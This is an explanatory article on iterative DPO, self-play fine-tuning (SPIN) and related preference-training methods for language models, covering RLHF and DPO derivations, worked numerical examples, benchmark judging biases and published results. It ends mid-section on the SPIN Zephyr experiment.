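# Iterative DPO, self-play fine-tuning and self-rewarding models as low-cost substitutes for online RLHF

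## RLHF, direct preference optimization and the source of the training responses

Iterative direct preference optimization, self-play fine-tuning and self-rewarding training are methods for improving a language model with responses that the model itself has written. They belong to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that has learned to predict text into an assistant that follows instructions. The established method for learning from preferences at that stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is laborious because the model has to keep writing new responses during training and a second model has to score them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which a Stanford group published in 2023, removed both requirements and let small groups train on an existing dataset of comparisons. The newer methods again train the model on its own responses, usually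 generated in a few large batches, and researchers have since measured how much of the benefit of full RLHF these methods recover.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this distribution a policy and write it π(y|x). Below, "the policy" means the model in training.

### The RLHF pipeline

The best-known form of the pipeline comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model, a network that gives a response a single score, to predict those rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce responses that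 the reward model scored highly, using 31,000 prompts without human labels. The contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into a probability of preference:

$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

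Here y_c is the chosen response, y_r is the rejected one and r is the reward. Equal scores give a 50% probability that y_c is preferred, and a 2-point lead for y_c gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, and DPO relies on this property.

The final step maximizes this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

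The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this step. The KL divergence measures this movement as the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses, and the coefficient β sets how strong the penalty is. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards responses on which the reward model is inaccurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The y ∼ π under the expectation means that the responses come from the policy itself, so their distribution changes with every update.

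Ouyang and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this step. The policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and a penalty is applied at each token (a word or piece of a word) for moving away from the reference model. A value network estimates the reward to expect at each point in the response, and the difference between the outcome and that estimate is the advantage. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. It clips the size of each change so that it can safely make several updates on one batch. As Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the usual setup therefore keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network.

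*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the value network. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments, and the group's average reward serves as the estimate of expected reward. Each response's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of four answers to a mathematics problem are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, their advantages are zero and the group contributes no reward signal.

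### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective and showed that a policy can be fitted to preferences without a separate reward model. For any reward function, the objective has a known exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

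The best policy's probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. With β = 0.1, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. The normalizing term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, so nobody can use the formula directly to build the policy.

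The next step turns the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response is β times the log ratio between the best policy and the reference model. The Bradley-Terry formula subtracts the reward of one response from that of another to the same prompt. Both contain β log Z(x), and the subtraction cancels it. What remains is a probability of preference that involves only the two models. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training in place of π* and fitted it to the labelled pairs by maximum likelihood, which yields the DPO loss for one pair:

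$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

Suppose β is 0.1 and training uses a single preference pair. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose training then raises the log probability of the chosen response from −120 to −115 and lowers that of the rejected response from −110 to −113. The log ratios are now +5 and −3, the margin is 0.1 × (5 + 3) = 0.8, and the loss falls to −log 0.690 = 0.371. The pair's weight in the gradient also falls, from 0.5 to 0.31, because pairs that the log ratios rank correctly get less weight than pairs they rank wrongly.

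The same loss can also occur when both responses become less likely. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls from −120 to −125 and that of the rejected one from −110 to −123, the log ratios are −5 and −13, and the margin is again 0.8. The lost probability has gone to other responses that nobody has labelled. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this pattern, preference displacement, as a core issue with DPO and a possible reason why methods that sample fresh responses can do better.

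### Who writes the responses, and when

The RLHF objective averages over responses from the current policy, while the DPO loss averages over whatever pairs the dataset contains. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outlined, the reference model writes both responses and people compare them. They expected practitioners to reuse public datasets instead, and largely did so themselves. For their summarization experiment, human raters had compared the outputs of a different but similarly trained model. For dialogue, the responses came from an unidentified large model, and the team first fine-tuned its own model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the data. The DPO loss can still be computed on such data, but the labels may cover few of the responses that the policy tends to give.

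Writers often conflate the distinction between offline and online training with the distinction between off-policy and on-policy data. Offline training uses a dataset fixed beforehand, while online training uses responses that the current model generates as training proceeds. On-policy responses come from the model being trained or a very recent copy, and off-policy responses come from any other source. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) organize their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, around the second distinction and treat it as related to the first but not identical. Online training as defined here always uses on-policy data, but offline training can use either kind. For example, the starting model can generate all the responses before training begins. Those responses are on-policy at the first update and become less so as the model changes.

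*DeepSeekMath* shows that drift in an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The model was trained on correct answers to mathematics problems, generated either by the starting model or by the current one. Both approaches performed about equally well early on, when the starting and current models were still similar, but training on the current model's answers performed clearly better later.

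Between a fixed file and fully online training lies a range of intermediate settings:

| Setting | When responses are generated | Which model writes them |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Before the project begins | Often other models |
| One-round regeneration | Once, just before training | The starting model |
| Iterative DPO | Before each of several rounds | The model from the previous round |
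| Semi-online DPO | Throughout training | A copy of the policy, refreshed every s steps |
| Fully online DPO | At every step (s = 1) | The current policy |

The number s, which counts the training steps between weight updates to the generating machines, comes from *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared runs with s set to 1, 5, 10 and 100. Larger values of s let these machines work in parallel for longer between updates. Iterative DPO works the same way but with less frequent updates, because the model trains on a whole batch of pairs before it writes the next batch.

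Papers do not always use the same names as the table. Lanchantin and colleagues use "offline DPO" for the case s = ∞, in which the generator receives the policy's weights once, before training starts. This is one-round regeneration, which differs from training on a public dataset written by other models. *DeepSeekMath* also classes DPO on samples from the starting model as offline. A reported gap between "offline" and "online" DPO can therefore reflect the effect of stale responses in one study and of responses written by other models in another.

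A group that refreshes the generator can keep the original reference model throughout or replace it at each refresh. Lanchantin and colleagues did both, in different runs. Replacing it makes the penalty measure distance from the latest copy, so the model can move much further from its starting point over a long run.

### The appeal of DPO to small groups, and the remaining doubt

University groups and open-source developers took up DPO because it generates no responses during training and its loss needs only four log probabilities per pair, which ordinary fine-tuning code can supply. On summaries of Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues reported win rates of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO against human-written summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, though their models had at most 6 billion parameters. Adoption still took months. Lambert, who worked on both of the models that changed opinion,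 Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, credits their success in late 2023 to a lower learning rate than others had tried. Groups that could not afford $100,000 to $1 million for human data could use UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which a stronger model rated other models' answers. In early December 2023, Lambert asked in his Interconnects newsletter post *Do we need RL for RLHF?* how DPO could make up for the lack of feedback on responses the policy itself generates. Starling's developers had just seen no significant gain from a preliminary DPO run and had chosen an online method, but they suspected that earlier preference training of their starting model was to blame. Lambert considered the evidence inconclusive, but in later comparisons offline DPO mostly performed worse than online methods.

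### The benchmarks and their judges

Three chat benchmarks recur in the experiments on these methods, and an AI model grades all three. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50% means parity with the baseline. Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the judge first writes its own solution, then rates the tested answer against a baseline's on a five-point scale, and repeats the comparison with the order swapped. MT-Bench is older and smaller, with 80 two-turn questions, and the judge usually grades each answer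 out of 10.

AI judges tend to favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by comparing the baseline model's answers under different prompts with its own standard answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. The paper corrects for this with a regression that separates the judge's preferences into the contributions of the model, the instruction and the difference in length. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which was 41.9% for the concise prompt and 51.6% for the detailed one. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models that had gone through RLHF dropped the most places, which fits the suspicion that some had gained their rank through length.

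GPT-4's bias toward longer summaries was already visible in the DPO experiments. Human raters preferred DPO summaries to PPO summaries in 58% of cases. GPT-4 preferred them in 47% of cases with a simple prompt, and in 54% when the prompt also asked which summary was more concise. Rafailov and colleagues attributed the difference to GPT-4's preference for longer and more repetitive summaries, although its individual judgments agreed with people's about as often as people agreed with each other. In the loops that follow, AI models often label the training pairs as well, so a preference for length can enter training through the labels and then raise the benchmark score.

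The benchmarks also differ in how well they separate similar models, which matters when an experiment compares successive rounds of one training run. Li and colleagues counted the pairs among 20 leading models whose confidence intervals did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs, length-controlled AlpacaEval 83.2% and MT-Bench 22.6%. Arena-Hard is their own benchmark, so its small lead over AlpacaEval deserves some caution. Its lead over MT-Bench is too large to dismiss on those grounds, and a gain of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench is weak evidence that another round of training helped.

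## Iterative DPO with a separate reward model

Iterative DPO brings back the reward model that DPO removed, but only to label data. In each round, the policy generates several responses to every prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and ordinary DPO trains the policy on preference pairs built from the scores. The updated policy then generates the responses for the next round. Generation, scoring and training run one after another, so the reward model doesn't have to be in memory while the policy trains. The method also needs no value network. The name comes from Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), who compared the method with their own loss in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*.

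### One round, step by step

A team from Salesforce and the University of Illinois, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published a detailed open recipe. With their settings, a round runs as follows:

1. Draw 20,000 prompts from a pool of 60,000, which comes from public datasets such as UltraFeedback.
2. Have the current policy write N responses to each prompt, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7. A higher temperature makes the sampling more random. Dong and colleagues give N as 8 in one place and 16 in another.
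3. Score every response with the reward model r.
4. For each prompt, take the response with the highest score as the chosen one and the response with the lowest score as the rejected one. Discard the rest.
5. Drop the pair if the two responses are the same.
6. Train with the DPO loss for two passes over the pairs, with β = 0.1, batches of 128 pairs and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.
7. Choose the reference model for the next round: either keep the starting model or replace it with the new policy. Dong and colleagues keep the starting model.
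8. Return to step 1 with the new policy. After three rounds, keep whichever policy does best on a validation set.

With two passes over 20,000 pairs, the policy gets about 310 updates before it generates new responses, while Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the generator every 100 steps in their least frequently refreshed semi-online run.

The reward model in step 3 scores one response at a time, so ranking eight responses takes eight scores. A model that compares two responses at a time could need up to 28 comparisons. Dong and colleagues also trained a comparison model, which scored higher (94.7% against 86.4%) on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of how often reward models pick the right response. They still used the scoring model, partly because it needs less computation and partly because a length penalty is easy to subtract from a single score.

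Groups also differ in what they carry from one round to the next. Xu and colleagues restart each round from the model fine-tuned only on demonstrations and train it on old and new pairs together. Dong and colleagues continue from the last round's weights and train only on the new pairs. Over three rounds, restarting means training on six batches of pairs (one, then two, then three), while continuing means training on three. Dong and colleagues report that continuing halved the training time and that they saw no loss of performance.

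### Two versions from December 2023

Xu and colleagues at Meta proposed the pairwise cringe loss. It raises the probability of the chosen response and, at each position in the rejected one, trains the model to rank the token below a likely alternative from its own predictions. A gate switches the loss off once the model clearly favours the chosen response. They trained with this loss for two rounds, then did the same with DPO for a fair comparison.

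Their experiment used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that supplies training data, a reward model and an AI judge. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 demonstrations, then ran the first round of DPO on 10,000 existing pairs with human labels. For the second round, the resulting model wrote four responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, and AlpacaFarm's reward model picked the best and the worst. DPO's win rate against Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, rose from 50.2% after the first round to 53.6% after the second. With the pairwise cringe loss, the win rate rose from 52.0% to 54.7%, and AlpacaFarm's existing PPO model scored 48.5%. The second round helped, but it added new prompts and more data as well as fresh responses, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the gain. The PPO score is weak evidence against PPO, because Xu and colleagues evaluated a model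 that others had trained and did not tune PPO themselves.

In the same month, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) arrived at iterative DPO through theory in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They treat RLHF as a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which a learner sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward. Here the context is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the learner maximizes the usual RLHF objective. Existing methods that use a fixed dataset find the best policy only if the data cover the entire space of prompts and responses, which grows exponentially with the length of the response. Dong and colleagues cite an RLHF run at Anthropic in which the average ratio between the trained policy's probabilities and the starting model's exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion. A dataset collected before training can hardly contain the responses such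 a policy gives.

The theoretical remedy is exploration. In each round the learner keeps two policies. The first is the best guess from all the data so far, and DPO can compute it. The second is chosen to produce responses whose estimated reward is most uncertain relative to the first, within a KL limit. Each policy generates one response in every pair, and labels on those pairs reduce the uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, one of the rounds yields a policy whose value is within ε of the best achievable. If the reward is a linear function of d features, the number of rounds grows roughly with d and the number of pairs per round with d/ε². Halving the permitted error therefore requires about four times as many pairs per round but barely changes the number of rounds.

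Nobody has a formula for that uncertainty outside the linear case, so practitioners use substitutes. Some groups sample the two responses at different temperatures, or from checkpoints at different stages of training. Dong and colleagues use the best and worst of eight responses, which is the reason for step 4 above. Choosing the best of n samples moves the distribution by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.2 for n = 8, so both responses stay close to what the policy would normally write. But step 4 selects responses with a large difference in score, while the theorem calls for responses whose scores are uncertain, so the proof supports the general idea of collecting new data in rounds better than it supports this particular rule. Xiong and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model with only supervised fine-tuning and report a 34.8% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

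### An open recipe for Llama-3-8B

*RLHF Workflow* presented a version of this work that outsiders could reproduce. The team started with Meta's Llama-3-8B base model, fine-tuned it on public instruction data, and trained the reward model on open preference datasets. The result can be compared with Meta's own post-trained version of the same model, for which Meta combined rejection sampling, DPO and PPO.

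| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 10.2 | 5.6 | 7.69 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | 8.17 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 31.3 | 29.1 | 8.46 |
| Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 20.6 | 8.16 |

Offline DPO already matched Meta's model, and the three rounds added 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.7 on Arena-Hard. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 74.2% after supervised fine-tuning to 80.7%, and scores on a coding test hardly changed. Dong and colleagues could raise the AlpacaEval 2 score to 44.8%, but academic scores then fell significantly. They chose the model in the table after reading its answers to randomly selected prompts, and they warn that small models may overfit these benchmarks.

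### Stopping after one round

Many groups run steps 1 to 6 only once. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) did so in *SimPO* to compare loss functions on models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose developers had not disclosed their preference training. Pairs from other models would have been a poor match for these models, so the starting model generated five new responses to each UltraFeedback prompt at temperature 0.8, and PairRM, a small public reward model, selected the best and the worst. The SimPO loss uses no reference model. Its reward is β times the average log probability per token, and it trains the model to give the chosen response a higher reward than the rejected one by a set margin.

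One round of ordinary DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 26.0% to 40.3% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, while SimPO raised it to 44.7%. DPO raised Mistral-7B-Instruct from 17.1% to 26.8%. A later run with a stronger reward model raised Google's Gemma-2-9B-it from 51.1% to 67.8% with DPO and 72.4% with SimPO. The SimPO version of Gemma also rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, so the improvement was not limited to scores from an AI judge.

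One round on Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave a final score of 40.3%, well above the 31.3% that Dong and colleagues reached in three rounds. This is weak evidence about how many rounds a group needs, because Meta had already trained the Instruct model on preferences and it started 16 points higher than Dong and colleagues' model.

The same models got worse at mathematics. DPO on the regenerated pairs cut the GSM8K accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 68.7% to 49.8%. The learning rate explains much of the drop, at least for SimPO. With labels from the stronger reward model and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, SimPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 53.7%, but accuracy on a zero-shot version of GSM8K fell from 78.5% to 57.4%. With half that learning rate, the win rate was 44.6% and the accuracy 77.0%. Gemma showed no such trade-off, and Meng and colleagues could not explain why.

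### Mathematics: an answer check as the labeller

For problems with a known answer, checking the answer can replace the reward model. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, 2024) gave a response a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the dataset's and 0 otherwise. They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and, for GSM8K, used only the roughly 7,500 training problems. In each round, the policy generated 30 solutions for each problem, from which they formed ten pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. They dropped problems with no incorrect solutions. After length filtering, 55,000 to 60,000 pairs remained per round. Each round's model was the reference model for the next.

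They also added a second term to the loss, the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{DPO}} \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_c|x)}{|y_c|}$$

Here |y_c| is the length of the chosen response and α is a weight, which they set to 1. The extra term counters preference displacement. In the earlier example, the DPO loss was 0.371 whether the chosen response's log probability rose to −115 or fell to −125. If the chosen response has 100 tokens, the extra term is 1.15 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. The total loss is then 1.521 or 1.621, so training favours making the chosen response more likely.

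Accuracy in percent developed as follows:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| DPO without the extra term, one round | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

On GSM8K, the extra term accounts for 11 of the 17.5 points gained in the first round. Pang and colleagues tracked log probabilities and found that correct solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the extra term. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions first and then running plain DPO did not help, reaching 60.3%. Fine-tuning on them without any DPO reached 65.2%, but also made incorrect solutions more likely. The method thus needed the extra term to keep correct solutions likely and the DPO term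 to make incorrect ones less likely.

The gains shrink with every round, in part because the prompts stay the same. As the policy improves, it also produces fewer of the wrong answers needed to form pairs. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000. For the later rounds, the team raised the sampling temperature, to 1.3 on GSM8K, to try to get more wrong answers. For GSM8K, the team also always added the human-written solution to the model's pool of correct ones. On a multiple-choice test such as ARC, the check can reward a response that reaches the right letter by luck after faulty reasoning, but accuracy still improved.

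In a control experiment, Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs in a single round, which raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%. Two rounds gave 78.0%. More pairs from the starting model therefore could not replace pairs from the improved one, although the second round's new reference model may also have contributed to the gain.

### What moving the reference model does

The choice in step 7 changes the policy at which the loop is aiming. Suppose that the reward r stays fixed and that every round finds the exact solution of the RLHF objective. If the last round's policy serves as the reference model, then round t gives

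$$\pi_t(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_t(x)}\,\pi_{t-1}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The same formula holds for π_{t−1}, with π_{t−2} on the right-hand side. Substituting it repeatedly, back to the starting policy π₀, multiplies the exponential factors together:

$$\pi_T(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The terms Z_t depend only on the prompt, so they merge into a single normalizing constant. The result is exactly the one-round solution with β/T in place of β. Four rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.025. A reward lead of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds by 2.7 in one round and by e⁴, or 55, in four. As T grows, the effective penalty for moving away from the starting policy approaches zero, and the probability concentrates on the response with the highest reward. Xiong and colleagues make a related comparison between a moving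 reference and classic policy-gradient methods, which maximize reward without a KL penalty.

With a fixed reference model, every round has the same exact solution, π₀ exp(r/β), normalized. Further rounds can only help the policy get closer to this solution, by supplying pairs of responses that the policy is now likely to generate. A gain over several rounds is therefore better evidence of the value of fresh data when the reference model is fixed, as in *RLHF Workflow*, than when it changes between rounds.

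If the reference model moves, the loosened penalty offers a second explanation. *AIPO* (2024) held the total amount of training data constant and found that spreading it over several rounds improved performance. The paper suggests that the new generator and the new reference model both contributed, but its loop updates the two together, so their effects cannot be separated. A single round with β/T would be the natural control. Pang and colleagues came close to this when they tried values of β from 0.05 to 1.0 on GSM8K and settled on 0.1. In the ideal calculation, one round at 0.05 equals two at 0.1. Since 0.05 was not the best value, there is some evidence that their second round did more than loosen the penalty, though their extra loss term makes the equivalence only approximate.

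Real training also departs from the calculation because step 4 always labels the higher-scoring response as the winner. DPO would recover r only if the labels followed the Bradley-Terry probabilities, under which a response with a slightly higher score sometimes loses. Without those occasional losses, the pairs don't show how large the difference in score was, and the loss keeps falling as the policy's implicit reward margin grows. So the learning rate and the number of updates limit how far the policy moves as much as β does.

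### The labeller as a confound

Most of these experiments compare a policy trained on newly generated and labelled responses with one that was not. Both the responses and the labels therefore change at once, and the labels may contain information that the policy lacks.

| Work | Starting model | Responses per prompt | Labeller | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-7B with supervised fine-tuning | 4 | AlpacaFarm's reward model | 2, the first on existing pairs |
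| Dong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B with supervised fine-tuning | 8 or 16 | Their own reward model, from open preference data | 3 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct and others | 5 | PairRM, later ArmoRM | 1 |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-2-70B-Chat | 20 or 30 | Match with the known answer | 3 or 4 |

Even a small open reward model, such as PairRM with 0.4 billion parameters, can carry outside knowledge through its training labels. In datasets such as UltraFeedback, those labels came from a stronger language model. A reward model that fits them learns to imitate the stronger model's judgments, and DPO then passes those judgments on to the policy. Part of the gain attributed to the model's own samples can therefore be distillation, the transfer of a stronger model's abilities to a weaker one. The risk of distillation is greater if the stronger model also helps to produce the pairs.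 *LegalDrill* (2026), on legal reasoning in small models, includes that option in its outline of iterative DPO, in which the current model generates each round's pairs by interacting with an environment or with a stronger teacher.

Two experiments changed the labeller and kept the rest of the recipe largely the same. Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, to label responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, although the responses were no fresher than before. Dong and colleagues ran their three-round loop with UltraRM-13B, an older public reward model, in place of their own, and most of the advantage of three rounds of fresh data disappeared. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 31.3% to 20.7%, below the 22.5% of their offline DPO model. On Arena-Hard the loop kept a small lead over offline DPO, 24.3% against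 22.4%. UltraRM-13B was much less accurate than their own reward model on reasoning comparisons and favoured long answers more strongly.

Fresh samples may still matter, because a good labeller may be useful precisely when it can judge what the policy writes now. To separate the effect of the labeller from that of fresh samples, an experimenter would need to relabel the old responses with the same reward model, then compare a policy trained on them with one trained on fresh responses. Without that control, the 8.8-point gap between offline and iterative DPO in *RLHF Workflow* can't be attributed to on-policy data alone.

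In the AlpacaFarm experiment, the benchmark supplied both the human preference pairs and the reward model, so the second round probably drew on little outside preference data, yet the win rate still rose by 3.4 points. Dong and colleagues conjecture that a model that judges responses generalizes better than one that writes them, which could explain why a labeller helps even when it has seen nothing new. Pang and colleagues' experiment holds the labeller constant more strictly, because the same answer check marked the pairs in a single round with twice the data and in a two-round run. The two-round run scored 3.2 points higher, and a reward model cannot explain the difference because none was used.

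## Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN

Iterative DPO needs a labeller to decide which of the policy's responses is better, but self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) does not. SPIN builds preference pairs from the demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning, always treating the demonstration as the chosen response and the model's own answer to the same prompt as the rejected one. Chen, Deng and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed the method in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). They asked whether a model could keep improving from demonstrations it had already seen, with no new human data and no feedback from a stronger model.

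### A game between two copies of one model

Chen and colleagues describe each round as a game. The opponent is the model from the last round, p_t, which writes an answer y′ to each prompt x. The main player is a function f that should give high values to demonstrations y and low values to the opponent's answers. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\,y\sim p_{\mathrm{data}},\;y'\sim p_t}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\big]$$

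where p_data is the distribution of the demonstrations and ℓ is a convex, decreasing function. With a straight line for ℓ, the values of f could grow without limit. The group therefore chose the logistic loss, ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), which flattens out as the gap z grows.

The opponent then moves. Its next version should write answers that f rates highly, with a penalty for straying from the last version:

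$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[f(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_t\big)$$

This is the RLHF objective with f as the reward, λ in place of β and the last round's model as the reference. Its exact solution is proportional to p_t exp(f/λ). SPIN allows only those functions f for which this solution is itself a language model p_θ, which means f = λ log(p_θ/p_t). The classifier and the next opponent are then the same network, and a single training run produces both. Putting this f into the first formula, and using log(1 + e^(−z)) = −log σ(z), gives

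$$L_{\mathrm{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'|x)}{p_t(y'|x)}\right)\right]$$

SPIN's logistic loss is the DPO loss with a new reference model in every round. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a training toolkit, calls the two losses identical. Chen and colleagues consider the methods fundamentally different because DPO starts from the Bradley-Terry model, does not by itself lead to repeated rounds, and has only one loss, while SPIN permits several. Those differences are in the derivation, and with the logistic loss, the computation is still iterative DPO, with each response labeled preferred or rejected according to its source.

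### Two theorems about where the loop stops

The first theorem assumes that ℓ is convex and decreasing, with a negative slope at zero, and that some setting of the model's parameters θ reproduces p_data exactly. It has two halves:

$$p_t=p_{\mathrm{data}}\;\Rightarrow\;\theta_t\ \text{minimizes}\ L_{\mathrm{SPIN}}\ \text{for every}\ \lambda\ge 0$$

$$p_t\neq p_{\mathrm{data}}\;\Rightarrow\;\theta_t\ \text{does not minimize}\ L_{\mathrm{SPIN}}\ \text{for some}\ \lambda$$

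In words, a model that already matches the demonstrations has no reason to change, and a model that doesn't match them can still improve if λ is chosen suitably. The second theorem gives the exact result of one round with the logistic loss, provided that training finds the global minimum and a language model can represent it:

$$p_{t+1}(y|x)\;\propto\;p_t(y|x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

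For example, a prompt might have two possible answers, A and B. The demonstrations give A 80% of the time, the model gives each answer half the time, and λ is 2. A is chosen and B rejected in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of pairs, while the reverse happens in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. The remaining pairs contain the same answer twice and have no effect. The loss is lowest when the margin for A over B is log(40/10) = log 4. Since the margin is λ times the change in log odds, the odds of A rise by a factor of √4 = 2, and the probabilities become 0.667 for A and 0.333 for B.

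In the second round the model writes A more often, so A is also rejected more often. Pairs that prefer A to B now make up 26.7% of the total, and pairs that prefer B to A make up 13.3%, a ratio of 2. The odds of A rise by a factor of √2, and the probabilities become (0.739, 0.261). Each round halves the remaining distance to the target in log odds. At (0.8, 0.2) the two kinds of pair are equally common, and training no longer shifts the probabilities. Iterative DPO with a fixed reward and a moving reference instead keeps shifting probability toward the highest-scoring response until the model produces only that response.

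Each exact round multiplies the remaining distance to the target by 1 − 1/λ, so λ = 1 reaches the target in one round and any value below 0.5 overshoots by more each round. Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for their first three rounds. With that value, an exact first round in the example would raise the odds of A to 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, when the target is four to one. Their runs stopped far short of the minimum, after two passes over the data at a low learning rate. The theorem therefore shows the direction in which the loss moves the model, but it doesn't describe the training that produced their results.

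Supervised fine-tuning has the same target, since its loss is also lowest when the model's distribution equals p_data. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect SPIN to produce a better model than perfect supervised fine-tuning. In practice, SPIN may get closer to p_data, because supervised fine-tuning only makes the demonstrations more likely, while SPIN also makes the answers the model gives instead less likely.

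### The experiment with Zephyr

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned for one pass over UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 dialogues. They had the model answer 50,000 prompts from that set. From the second round on, they added the previous round's pairs to the new ones and trained on all 100,000. Their main measure was the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has six tests of knowledge and reasoning, including GSM8K. Round 1 in the table is the round they call 0.

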